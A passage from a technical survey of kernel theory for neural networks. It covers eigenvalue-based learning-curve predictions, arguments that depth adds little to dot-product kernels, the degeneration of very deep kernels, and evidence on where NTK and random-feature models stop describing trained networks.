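In the fourth step, simple averages would count the same part of the target more than once, because the Hermite polynomials are not quite orthogonal on real images. Karkada and colleagues therefore orthogonalise the polynomials on 80,000 examples, starting with the lowest degrees, and keep up to 30,000 of them. The result can be reused for other kernels, and the method never computes or diagonalises a Gram matrix.

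They tested it on CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The targets were single polynomials, random combinations of polynomials, and real classification tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. The predicted curves closely followed the measured errors of Gaussian and Laplace kernels and of the ReLU NTK. For polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many examples would halve the error, including the constant factors. Karkada and colleagues show these results in plots and do not give a single measure of accuracy.

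The unequal variances were essential, because treating the images as Gaussian with equal variances in all directions gave clearly wrong curves. Diagonalising a Gram matrix of 25,000 images gave good predictions that worsened as the number of training examples approached 25,000.

Karkada and colleagues also looked for conditions under which their approximation breaks down and found three:

- **Narrow kernels.** If the kernel gives too much weight to high degrees, the predicted eigenvalues are wrong.
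- **Few effective dimensions.** The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK are not smooth where two inputs coincide, so they need inputs of nearly equal length. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough, but the raw CIFAR-5m images have only about 9. For these kernels, the experiments therefore partly equalised the variances and rescaled every image to unit length. The Gaussian kernel worked without either step.
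- **Data that are far from Gaussian.** The approximation was worse for MNIST digits than for photographs, and worse still for a table of mushroom characteristics.

The same eigenvalues predict the order in which trained networks learn polynomials. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that the hidden layers changed substantially during training. Each network learned a single target polynomial from fresh examples at every step, using either Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images. The training time needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to 1/√μ, where μ is the predicted eigenvalue computed from the NTK. In the kernel regime, training time is proportional to 1/μ. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to learn in the kernel regime, but only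 about 100 times as long in these networks. Changing the width, depth, learning rate or batch size did not affect the exponent. The experiment measured training time, not the number of examples required, so it does not show that the predicted learning curves hold for trained networks.

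## What depth adds to a dot-product kernel

A network in the kernel regime learns according to its kernel's eigenvalues, so depth can help it only by producing a better kernel than one hidden layer can. For fully connected networks, there is a short argument that it cannot:

1. Adding a layer inserts one power series with nonnegative coefficients into another, which again gives nonnegative coefficients. The sums and products in the NTK recursion preserve them too. On the unit sphere, a deep network with normalised activations therefore has a dot-product kernel that satisfies Schoenberg's condition for all dimensions.
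2. Every kernel that satisfies this condition is also the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation.
3. In the kernel regime, two infinitely wide networks with the same NTK make the same predictions throughout training, once one subtracts the random function that each computed before training.

For every deep fully connected network in this regime, some network with one hidden layer therefore learns the same functions from the same data.

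### One hidden layer for any kernel

Suitable activations have Hermite coefficients ±√a_k for the NNGP kernel and ±√(a_k/(k + 1)) for the NTK. Simon and colleagues proved that no other activations produce these kernels when the weights have unit variance and there are no biases.

For example, the NTK of two ReLU layers begins with 0.686 + 0.958t + 0.616t². With positive signs, the matching one-layer activation begins with

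0.828 + 0.692z + 0.453(z² − 1)/√2.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network with two hidden layers differs from its NNGP kernel. With one hidden layer, the two kernels always have the same constant term, but with two hidden ReLU layers the constant term is 0.494 for the NNGP kernel and 0.686 for the NTK. The argument therefore has to subtract the untrained function, whose covariance is the NNGP kernel.

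In *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) derived the NTK coefficients for any depth from the Hermite coefficients of the activation. They observed that the NTK coefficients decay faster when the Hermite coefficients do.

Adding layers rules out some kernels, such as t + t², an example from Simon and colleagues. If a network has two or more nonlinear layers, its NNGP kernel is a composition f(g(t)) of two nonlinear power series with nonnegative coefficients. Each series has a term of degree 2 or higher, so the composition has a term of degree 4 or higher, which cannot cancel because no coefficient is negative. The NTK also has this term, since it equals the NNGP kernel plus further nonnegative terms. Therefore, only a network with exactly one nonlinear layer can have the kernel t + t², even if deeper networks are allowed a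 different activation in each layer.

### A shallow network that imitates a deep one

Simon and colleagues tested the construction on networks of finite width. Polynomial activations were unsuitable, because networks that used them generally diverged during training. Low-degree polynomials also fit the ReLU NTK poorly near t = 1, where its slope is infinite. They therefore combined a shifted ReLU, a cosine and a linear function, and adjusted seven constants until the NTK of one hidden layer matched that of four ReLU layers. Apart from a small cosine term, the result was roughly

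3.8 max(z − 1.06, 0) + 0.1z + 0.9.

They then trained networks with 4,096 units per layer to predict the quality of red wines from 11 measurements, using 800 training examples. The engineered network's training and test errors closely followed those of the four-layer ReLU network throughout training. A ReLU network with one hidden layer took many times longer to reach a low training error.

At this width the engineered network has about 70,000 weights, and the four-layer network has about 50 million. When Simon and colleagues gave both the same number of weights, the engineered network had lower test error. Results on two other small datasets were similar. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images the two networks still behaved alike, but the engineered one no longer used fewer weights, because each first-layer unit already has 3,072 weights.

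All these inputs had the same length, as the theory requires. When Simon and colleagues normalised only the average length, the match remained nearly perfect on the wine data, except for the test error late in training. On a second dataset, the match was poor by some measures.

### The parity experiment

Researchers once used the parity problem to illustrate the need for deep networks. In Simon and colleagues' version, an input has 11 coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is 1 if an odd number of them are +1, and −1 otherwise. They trained on half of the 2,048 possible inputs and tested on the other half.

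Changing a single coordinate reverses the label, but ReLU kernels give such neighbouring inputs high similarity. Changing all 11 coordinates also reverses the label, and a kernel with only odd powers of t has this symmetry built in. If such a kernel also falls quickly towards zero away from t = ±1, it should predict correctly whenever the opposite of a test input is in the training set, as it is for about half of the test inputs. Its predictions on the rest are no better than chance, so the expected accuracy is 75%. The activation sin(6z) gives a kernel of this kind, with its largest coefficients near degree 36.

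| Model | Test accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Four ReLU layers | 29% | 2.82 |
| One layer with 10 sin(6z) | 82% | 0.67 |
| One layer with ½ sin(6z) | 100% | 0.02 |
| Expected for an ideal odd kernel | 75% | 0.50 |

The trained networks had 128 units per layer, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The ReLU network did worse than guessing, as expected of a method that gives neighbours the same label.

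The two sine networks have the same NTK up to a factor of 400. In the kernel regime, this factor would change only the speed of training, so the kernel cannot explain why one network learned parity perfectly and the other did not. Simon and colleagues write that the explanation will require ideas beyond the kernel regime. They chose the constants after some experimentation, to show both kinds of behaviour.

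One plausible explanation is that a network with smaller outputs has to change its hidden weights more to fit the labels. A good solution is also within reach, because a single unit sin(6ω·x) computes parity exactly, up to sign, on inputs rescaled to unit length if every entry of ω is 0.87 or −0.87. Both are ordinary values for a standard Gaussian weight. The experiment is good evidence that a shallow network can solve a problem thought to require depth, but the perfect score is not evidence for the kernel theory.

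### Deep and shallow ReLU kernels

Simon and colleagues changed the activation to make up for the missing layers. Bietti and Bach kept ReLU and asked how adding layers changes the eigenvalues.

By their rule, the decay of the eigenvalues depends on the fractional powers of s in κ(1 − s) and κ(−1 + s). For one ReLU layer,

κ₁(1 − s) = 1 − s + cs^(3/2) + …, with c = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30.

Applying κ₁ again keeps the term −s and adds another cs^(3/2). After L layers the expansion is therefore 1 − s + Lcs^(3/2) + …, with the same exponent. At the other end, t = −1, the exponent is also 3/2, and the coefficient shrinks with depth. For the NTK the expansion is

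K_L(1 − s) = L + 1 − (L(L + 1)/2)(√2/π)√s + ….

At any fixed depth L, the eigenvalues decay like k^(−d−2) for the NNGP kernel and k^(−d) for the NTK. The constants in front grow in proportion to L for the NNGP kernel and L² for the NTK. A network with one hidden layer and no biases is a partial exception, because from some degree on, every second degree has eigenvalue zero.

When the eigenvalues of two kernels decay at the same rate and none is zero, their kernel spaces contain the same functions, and the norms differ by at most a constant factor. Additional ReLU layers therefore do not add rougher functions to the space.

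Bietti and Bach tested whether depth matters in practice by fitting exact kernel ridge regressions to 50,000 images from each of two datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| ReLU layers | MNIST, NNGP | MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, NNGP | Fashion-MNIST, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.60 | 98.49 | 90.75 | 90.65 |
| 2 | 98.67 | 98.53 | 90.87 | 90.62 |
| 3 | 98.66 | 98.49 | 90.89 | 90.55 |
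| 4 | 98.65 | 98.46 | 90.88 | 90.50 |

Within each column, accuracy varies by no more than 0.15 percentage points. With a finite number of random features, depth did some harm. On a synthetic four-dimensional problem with about √n features, one random ReLU layer predicted better than two, despite having fewer weights.

Holzmüller and Schölpple proved that, with random biases, the kernel space is also the same at every depth for other continuous activations that are smooth except for a jump in some derivative at zero. For smooth activations that are not polynomials, the space at every depth contains all polynomials, and every function in it is infinitely differentiable, but the theorem does not establish that spaces of different depths are equal.

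Depth does change the space for two kinds of activation:

- **Step units.** With L layers, the eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel decay like k^(−d+1−2^(1−L)), more slowly with each layer, so rougher functions enter the space. But gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers, because the gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere.
- **Polynomials.** An activation of degree m gives polynomials up to degree m with one layer, and up to degree mᴸ with L layers.

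Neither exception contradicts the general argument, since one layer with a different activation still has the same kernel.

### What happens in very deep networks

In the population model of Liang and Tran-Bach, where each individual has k children with probability a_k, the L-layer NNGP kernel is the mean of tᶻ, with Z the number of descendants in generation L. The kernel's behaviour for large L depends on the mean number of children,

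m = Σ k a_k = κ′(1).

If m ≤ 1, the population eventually dies out, unless every individual has exactly one child, as with a linear activation. After extinction, Z = 0 and tᶻ = 1, so the kernel approaches 1 with depth for every t between 0 and 1. ReLU is the borderline case, m = 1, and its kernel approaches 1 slowly. For perpendicular inputs, it is 0.87 after ten layers and about 0.996 after 100.

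If m > 1, the population dies out with some probability ξ < 1 and otherwise grows without limit. The kernel then approaches ξ for 0 ≤ t < 1 and stays at 1 for t = 1. Centred activations have a₀ = 0, so every individual has at least one child and ξ = 0. Centring and rescaling ReLU, for example, gives m ≈ 1.47. Two inputs with inner product 0.9 then have kernel value 0.30 after ten layers and 0.02 after twenty.

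A kernel that treats all pairs of different inputs alike is useless for prediction. Suppose the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ξ everywhere else. Without a ridge, kernel regression fits every training label, but at every new input it predicts

ȳ · nξ/(nξ + 1 − ξ),

where ȳ is the mean training label. For large n and ξ > 0, this is almost exactly the mean label, and for ξ = 0 it is zero. Deep ReLU kernels approach the same situation with ξ close to 1, because the gap between the kernel value and 1 shrinks like 4.5π²/L² whatever the value of t < 1.

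The ReLU NTK also becomes uninformative with depth. The factor κ₀(Σ_{l−1}) in its recursion is about 1 − 3/l for large l, so K_l ≈ (1 − 3/l)K_{l−1} + 1, which gives K_l ≈ l/4. The kernel divided by its value at t = 1 therefore approaches 1/4 for any two different inputs.

For m > 1 and under a mild condition on the coefficients, Liang and Tran-Bach proved that, as L grows, the kernel value at t = exp(−τ/m^L) approaches a limit that still depends on τ. A deep kernel therefore separates inputs mainly where 1 − t is around m^(−L), which is about 0.0005 for centred ReLU with 20 layers.

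Depth does, however, make the training labels easier to fit. Liang and Tran-Bach considered random inputs on a sphere with log n well below d. For centred activations that satisfy a symmetry condition, a depth of order log n is enough to bring every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix close to 1. The labels are then easy to fit numerically, but the predictions for new inputs may be no better than a constant.

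Their experiments showed this loss of accuracy. They used both raw images and the outputs of the last convolutional layer of VGG11, a network trained on CIFAR10, as inputs. With features compressed from 1, 4 and 8 centred ReLU layers, test accuracy was 78%, 74% and 30%. Cutting the series off at degree 20 may have contributed to the drop at 8 layers, since the mean degree at that depth is m⁸ ≈ 21. With sigmoid units, for which m is only about 1.03, accuracy stayed at 77%.

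Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, also change the kernel more slowly. If the new kernel is (1 − r)κ(t) + rt, then m becomes 1 + (1 − r)(m − 1). For centred ReLU and r = 0.9, m becomes about 1.05 instead of 1.47. Liang and Tran-Bach suggest that this is one reason residual networks still work with more layers.

### Where depth can still matter

Equal rates of decay still allow different constants. For large even k, the eigenvalues of the ten-layer ReLU NNGP kernel are about five times those of the one-layer kernel. Moreover, the theorem concerns large k, whereas in high dimensions mostly the first few degrees matter, and depth changes those considerably:

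| ReLU layers | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Higher degrees | a⋆/a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.302 | 0.138 | 0.067 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.97 |

As before, a₁ is the linear coefficient and a⋆ is the sum of all higher ones, which acts as a built-in ridge when n is proportional to d. In the rules-and-facts model with 10% random labels, the best value of (a⋆ + λ)/a₁ was 0.94. Three ReLU layers give a ratio close to this without any explicit ridge, so they could memorise all the facts and still learn the rule almost as well as the best kernel regression. One ReLU layer could not do both, but a one-layer network with the kernel exp(1.2(t − 1)) could, so a better choice of activation gives the same advantage without depth.

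The theorem guarantees a suitable activation only at infinite width, and a finite network may need many units to approximate the target kernel well. Simon and colleagues used 262,144 units to match their target kernels closely with polynomial activations of degree 5. Reversing the signs of two Hermite coefficients reduced the random error, while higher degrees generally required more width. Their combination of ReLU and cosine worked with far fewer units, but they found it by numerical search.

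The argument does not apply to convolutional networks because their kernels depend on the inner products of many patches. A fully connected layer with rotation-invariant weights has a kernel that depends only on the inner product of the whole inputs, so no activation can make it equivalent to a convolutional network. Simon and colleagues recommend studying convolutional and other structured networks to understand the value of depth. Bietti and Bach say that their theorem does not rule out benefits of depth in such networks.

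The argument also does not cover networks whose hidden layers change substantially during training. If all the weights can be chosen freely, some functions require far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. Telgarsky, for example, constructed sawtooth functions that deep ReLU networks of constant width compute exactly but that networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many units to approximate. These results are consistent with the kernel theorems because they concern the best possible weights, not random weights or those that training in the kernel regime reaches.

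### Composition and the number of features

Composition might also reduce the number of random features needed for a particular function. Tian (2025) states a theorem to this effect in *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*. The first-layer features are σ(a·x + b), and averaging their products over a fixed distribution of the parameters (a, b) gives a kernel K₁. The second-layer features are σ(K₁(a, x) + b), with K₁ computed exactly. Only the outermost layer's parameters are random, and training adjusts only the coefficients of the resulting features.

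For ReLU, Tian constructs a target on the line segment x = sv, where v is a unit vector and s is between 0 and 1. The distribution gives positive probability to the single point (v, B), with B large. The slope of G(s) = K₁(v, sv) is then at least some m⋆ that grows in proportion to B. The target is a tent function of G(s), so it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as G(s) increases.

A two-layer network needs three different features for this target, and the norm is at most 8√3/Δ, where Δ = G(1) − G(0). In a one-layer network, the slope of a function along the segment is at most a constant σ_v times its norm, so any close approximation to the target must have a norm of at least about 2m⋆/(σ_vΔ). The Monte Carlo bound on the number of features is proportional to the squared norm. Tian concludes that one layer needs on the order of m⋆² times as many features as two layers, and this factor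 can be arbitrarily large.

The proof does not establish this conclusion. The Monte Carlo bound gives a sufficient number of features but does not show that this many are necessary. It also contains the largest mean square of a feature on the segment. Tian treats this quantity as fixed, but it grows roughly like B² for one layer and B⁴/64 for two, which cancels the growth of m⋆² ≈ B²/64. The target also does not become harder for one layer as B grows, since it approaches an ordinary tent with slope 2. Tian also states a version for bounded activations with bounded slope, but there m⋆ cannot exceed a fixed multiple of σ_v, so the claimed advantage cannot grow without limit.

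Even if a theorem of this kind were correct, it would not contradict the earlier ones. Tian keeps the activation fixed when adding a layer, whereas Simon and colleagues change it to obtain the same kernel. Tian's distribution also favours the direction v, and the inputs differ in length, so the kernels are not dot-product kernels on a sphere.

A function can have a smaller norm under a deeper kernel, and by the Monte Carlo bound in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, fewer features may then be enough. For ReLU networks with random biases on the sphere, Bietti and Bach's result implies that the norm changes by at most a constant factor between two given depths. There is no such limit for a quadratic activation, because two layers can produce polynomials up to degree 4, but one layer cannot produce a cubic function at any norm. A single layer with a suitable activation of degree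 4 has the same kernel as those two layers, so each function has the same norm under both.

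## Where random features stop describing trained networks

Results about kernels apply to trained networks through an inference with three steps:

1. Training barely changes the hidden weights of a very wide network.
2. Training such a network is therefore kernel regression with its NTK.
3. Facts about kernel regression therefore explain what trained networks learn.

The step from a fixed kernel to kernel regression is sound. For the squared loss, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a closed-form expression for the predictions at every moment of training. Whether the other two steps hold depends on how people build and train networks, and for which tasks.

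### How far the weights move

A wide network's predictions can be close to its kernel's. In *Neural Tangents* (2019), the exact infinite-width prediction agrees very well with an ensemble of 100 trained networks of width 2,048. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds in experiments on the unit sphere that the gap between network and kernel predictions shrinks as width grows.

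The widths that guarantee this behaviour can be very large. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026), the sufficient width is of order 1/λ_min², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK's Gram matrix. A single pair of nearly identical training inputs can make this bound enormous by bringing λ_min close to zero. For a simplified attention layer, *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) derives a sufficient width of order c⁶n log n/ε², where c is a condition number of the inputs' Gram matrix. With c = 10, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this width is about 10¹³ units. The paper acknowledges that this width may not be necessary, so its title claims more than it proves.

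The correspondence between neural networks and kernels depends on the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate as well as on width, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Experiments by Lee (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, show that large learning rates and weight decay break it. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, write that the correspondence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and that nearly all practical networks are much narrower than that.

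### The cost of treating all directions alike

Suppose the target is a cubic function of u·x, where u is an unknown direction in 100 dimensions. Specifying u takes only 99 numbers. But rotating the data leaves a dot-product kernel unchanged, so kernel regression treats every possible u alike. The cubic functions for all these directions together span all 171,600 cubic harmonics, so the counting argument for polynomial degrees still applies. Kernel regression therefore needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a function of degree k, even if the function depends on a single direction.

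Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, proved that this barrier extends beyond uniform data. They define the effective dimension as the sum of the input variances divided by the largest one. If it grows like n^β, a broad class of rotation-invariant kernels, including fully connected NTKs of any depth, can learn at most polynomials of degree 2⌊2/β⌋, or ⌊2/β⌋ if the inputs are rescaled to equal length. For β = 1/2 these limits are 8 and 4. The sharper result for uniform data on the sphere gives a limit of 2, and Donhauser and colleagues say their own limits are not tight. They also found that, for the Laplace and exponential kernels, the norm of the function x₁ on the cube [0, 1]^d keeps growing with d. Guarantees that assume a bounded norm therefore stop being useful in high dimensions, even for this function.

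Unequal variances in the data can remove the disadvantage of rotation symmetry. By the product formula for Gaussian data, a cubic function of a direction with variance γ has an eigenvalue of about γ³ under the kernel eᵗ. This is 10⁻⁶ when 100 directions each have variance 0.01, but 0.125 for a direction with variance 0.5. Rotation symmetry is therefore a disadvantage mainly when the labels depend on a direction other than those along which the inputs vary most.

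### What one gradient step changes

A network can escape the symmetry by turning its hidden weights towards u. Take f(x) = Σ wⱼσ(ωⱼ·x)/√D with random unit vectors ωⱼ, standard Gaussian inputs, and outputs close to zero at the start. Let the labels be y = g(u·x), with mean 0 and variance 1. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate η, moves ωⱼ by ηwⱼ/√D times the vector

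vⱼ = (1/n) Σ yᵢσ′(ωⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

With unlimited data, integration by parts gives

vⱼ = Au + Bωⱼ,  A = Σ k c_k b_k τᵏ⁻¹,

where c_k and b_k are the Hermite coefficients of g and σ, and τ = u·ωⱼ is typically of order 1/√d. The term Bωⱼ changes only the length of the weight vector. The term Au points along the same line for every unit. If g has a linear part, A is close to c₁b₁, which does not shrink with the dimension.

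With n examples, sampling noise adds a random vector of length about √(d/n). Suppose g is an equal mixture of the Hermite polynomials H₁ and H₃, with normalised ReLU units, d = 100 and n = 10,000. Then A = 0.5 and the noise has length 0.1, so vⱼ lies about 11° from the line through u, whereas a random vector is nearly perpendicular to it. If the step is large, the hidden units respond almost only to u·x. With random biases, the last layer only has to fit a curve in one variable, which takes few examples. A cubic along a direction 11° from that line captures about 89% of the variance of g's cubic part. With 10,000 examples, the kernel exp(t − 1) learns about 3% of a cubic harmonic.

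The step size η determines which of the two descriptions applies. If η is of order 1, each ωⱼ moves by order 1/√D, and the network stays in the kernel regime. If η is of order √D, each ωⱼ moves by order 1, and the new features still define a kernel, but it depends on u and is no longer a dot-product kernel.

This advantage requires the target to have a low-degree component. If the lowest degree that g and σ share is s, then A is only of order d^(−(s−1)/2), and a single step finds u only if n is well above dˢ. For a purely cubic target, n must be well above d³, which is no better than the kernel's requirement.

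*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on an exclusive-or task with part of the input region held out. Networks with small initial weights learned a low-dimensional projection, ignored irrelevant inputs and predicted correctly in the held-out region. Networks in the kernel regime kept their random projections and failed there.

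### Targets learned in stages

Over many steps, one part of a target can help the network find the next. Let the inputs have coordinates +1 or −1 and let

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

At the start, the gradient for a unit's weight on x₁ is of order 1. The gradient for its weight on x₂ comes mainly from the term x₁x₂ and is proportional to the unit's current weight on x₁, which is only of order 1/√d. Once the weight on x₁ has grown to order 1, so has the gradient for the weight on x₂, and the same then happens with x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the weights don't grow in sequence like this, because the gradient for each is proportional to the product of the other two, which starts at order 1/d.

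*The Merged-Staircase Property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) makes this precise for networks with one hidden layer whose weights move substantially during training, and for targets that depend on a fixed number of coordinates. On the order of d examples are enough to learn almost every target whose products can be arranged so that each introduces at most one new coordinate, but not targets without this property. No linear method on fixed features, including the NTK, learns the targets with this property as efficiently. A dot-product kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the term x₁x₂x₃, whether or not the target also contains the simpler terms.

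### Matching a single ReLU unit

Counting examples leaves open whether frozen features could represent the target if data were unlimited. In 2019, Yehudai and Shamir, in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound for a very simple target, a single ReLU unit max(w*·x + b*, 0). They assume the following:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian in d > 40 dimensions.
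- The weight vector w* has length d², and |b*| is at most 6d³ + 1.
- Each feature is a function of Wx, where the rows of W are uniformly random unit vectors, and its root-mean-square value is at most exp(d/40).
- The combination Σ uⱼfⱼ(x) of D features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50.

For every such w* there is then a bias b* for which, with high probability,

D · max |uⱼ| ≥ exp(cd)/(48d²),

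where c is a universal constant. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must be exponential in d. The features may be deep networks with a random first layer. A second version allows any features chosen without knowledge of the target, including those of the linearised NTK, but it guarantees only that some w* is hard.

The proof combines about 6d² ReLU units into a triangular wave along one direction. The wave oscillates so quickly that, for nearly every direction, its correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small. If random features with moderate weights could fit each of the ReLU units, they could also fit the wave, which is impossible.

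The printed constants need correcting. The proof takes the mean square of the wave to be at least d, but it is about 1/3, because the wave stays between −1 and 1 on almost all inputs. The proof also adds the squared errors of the individual ReLU fits as if the errors were uncorrelated. With both steps corrected, the same argument gives an exponential bound for weight vectors of length of order d³ instead of d².

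The target is easy for a network that can adjust its hidden weights, because one unit represents it exactly, and Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient methods can learn single ReLU units. For random features, much of the difficulty comes from the accuracy required. In 100 dimensions, w*·x has a typical size of 10,000, but the theorem requires a root-mean-square error of 0.14.

At fixed accuracy the answer changes. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, consider inputs that are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d and any target whose slope never exceeds L. Writing ε for the root-mean-square error, they proved that the number of random ReLU units needed in the worst case is exponential in

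min((L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)),

up to constant factors in the exponent. If L/ε is fixed, this is polynomial in d. A ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 has L = 1, so a polynomial number of random units can match it to any fixed accuracy. Yehudai and Shamir's target has L/ε ≈ 7d², which makes the bound exponential, so the two results are consistent.

But the power of d in this polynomial grows with L²/ε². One of Hsu and colleagues' hard functions is proportional to sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)), which varies along only one direction. For d = 100 and L/ε = 36, their theorem applies with ℓ = 4, and fewer than about 980,000 random ReLU units fail to reach the required accuracy at least half the time. Nine ReLU units whose weights all point along that direction are enough, because they can form a triangular wave close to the sine. The lower bound holds for output weights of any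 size. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem limits their size, but they had conjectured that this limit was unnecessary.

### Daniely's theorem on hierarchical targets

When every example in the data has many labels, a network keeps some of the power of learned features even if half of the weights in every layer stay random. Daniely proved this in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (January 2026).

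Each input has coordinates between −1 and 1 and comes with p labels, each +1 or −1. The labels form a hierarchy of r levels, which the algorithm does not know. A label on the first level is the sign of a polynomial in the input. The polynomial has degree at most K, a coefficient vector of norm at most M, and an absolute value between 1 and B. A label on a higher level is the sign of such a polynomial in the labels below it, and the polynomial's absolute value must stay between 1 and B even if each of those labels changes by up to ξ.

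For example, suppose the final label is the product of eight coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the other labels include the products of suitable pairs and groups of four. Each level is then made up of degree-2 polynomials of the previous level. A dot-product kernel trained only on the inputs and the final label has to fit a degree-8 polynomial, which in 100 dimensions is one of 186 billion possible products of eight coordinates.

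The network is residual, so each layer adds something to the vector h that it receives:

h → h + Aσ(Wh + b).

The entries of W and b are random Gaussians that never change. The matrix A starts at zero. Training goes through the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, and each layer's matrix A solves a convex problem. The activation must be bounded, non-constant and have a bounded slope, which excludes ReLU. With γ = min(1/B, ξ)/32, the theorem requires, up to constants and logarithms,

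- more than r(⌈ln(8n/ξ)/γ⌉ + 1) layers,
- a width of (M + 1)⁴p²ᴷ/γ²ᴷ⁺⁴.

The expected error is then at most of order L²(M + 1)⁴p²ᴷ⁺¹/(γ²ᴷ⁺⁴n), where L is the number of layers. These bounds are polynomial for fixed K but far from practical. With K = 2, M = 1, γ = 1/64 and 1,000 labels, the width is about 4 × 10²⁷, and a million examples require over 1,000 layers per level. Daniely expects that the bounds can be improved considerably.

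Each step of the proof trains a layer by fitting a linear predictor on random features of the previous layer's output. A wide enough random layer can approximate any polynomial of degree K with moderate coefficients, so the first layer learns the first-level labels as an ordinary random-feature method would. Its outputs have the right signs but may be far from +1 and −1. The next layers bring them closer by approximating the function (3z − z³)/2, which turns 0.5 into 0.69 and, when applied again, into 0.87. Once the outputs are close enough to the labels, another random-feature fit learns the second level from them. The whole network has no fixed kernel, because each later fit starts from a representation that earlier fits learned.

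The extra labels make this possible. Any circuit of polynomial size belongs to the class if its intermediate results are among the labels, even a circuit that computes a cryptographic function, which is probably impossible to learn from inputs and final outputs alone. Earlier results of this kind covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Daniely also shows that enough random majority votes over the intermediate results can replace them as labels and still form a learnable hierarchy. The theorem doesn't cover examples with missing labels or training all the layers together, though both are usual in practice.

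### Exact NTK regression and trained networks on the same data

The separations so far concern targets that theorists designed. Exact comparisons on natural data long remained small because they require evaluating the kernel for every pair of inputs. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) notes that researchers had measured how error falls as the amount of data grows over many orders of magnitude for networks, but not for the corresponding kernels.

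Vyas and colleagues compared how quickly error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network of width 64 to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m images, and fitted two kernels to the same data, the network's infinite-width NTK and its finite-width NTK at initialisation. They used the NTK scaling so that all three methods would agree at infinite width. The classification error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

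| Method | β | Factor of extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 |
| NTK of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 |

A comparison at one dataset size can therefore be misleading. If the infinite-width kernel has a 10% lower error at some n and these exponents hold, the network matches it when both are trained on about 3.1 times as much data. From 1,000 to a million examples, the network's error would fall by a factor of 8.3 and the kernel's by a factor of 4.4.

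The gap persisted at widths of 16 and 1,024, where the network's exponents were 0.276 and 0.279. It also persisted with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum and without early stopping. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the exponent to 0.262, and one three times higher raised it to 0.333, as one would expect if larger steps change the features more. With 4,000 examples, the network's error first fell as the width increased, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

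*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (October 2026) makes a comparison using synthetic in-context learning. The model receives several input–output pairs from a task and has to predict the output for a new input. The outputs depend on one direction of the input.

| Examples | Learner | Memorisation error | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
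| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With 33 times as much data, the kernel overtook the feature learner on memorisation but hardly improved on generalisation. The tasks were built around a hidden direction, so they favour feature learning more than natural data might.

### Where the kernel description holds up

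Kernels compete well with trained networks when neither the architecture nor learning in the hidden layers would help much. In Lee's experiments, kernel methods outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. The NNGP kernel often beat the NTK, which counts against the view that the NTK's advantage comes from describing the training of all layers.

The kernel also describes the beginning of training, before the weights have moved far. Earlier studies suggested that the NTK of a finite network changes quickly at first and then settles, so a new fixed kernel might describe the rest of training. Vyas and colleagues found instead that the NTK kept improving at a steady rate through most of training.

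Even when the features change, kernel theory can predict what a network learns first. Karkada and colleagues' networks learned polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues, though on a different timescale. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) extends this approach to in-context linear regression. Each training task is a vector β from a finite set. The model is given noisy values yᵢ of β·xᵢ at several inputs xᵢ and predicts the value at a new input x_new. The best predictor for the training tasks identifies the task and uses its memorized β, while the best predictor for new tasks performs ridge regression on the examples in the context. To leading order, the ridge prediction is built from products yᵢxᵢ·x_new, which have degree 3 in the model's input.

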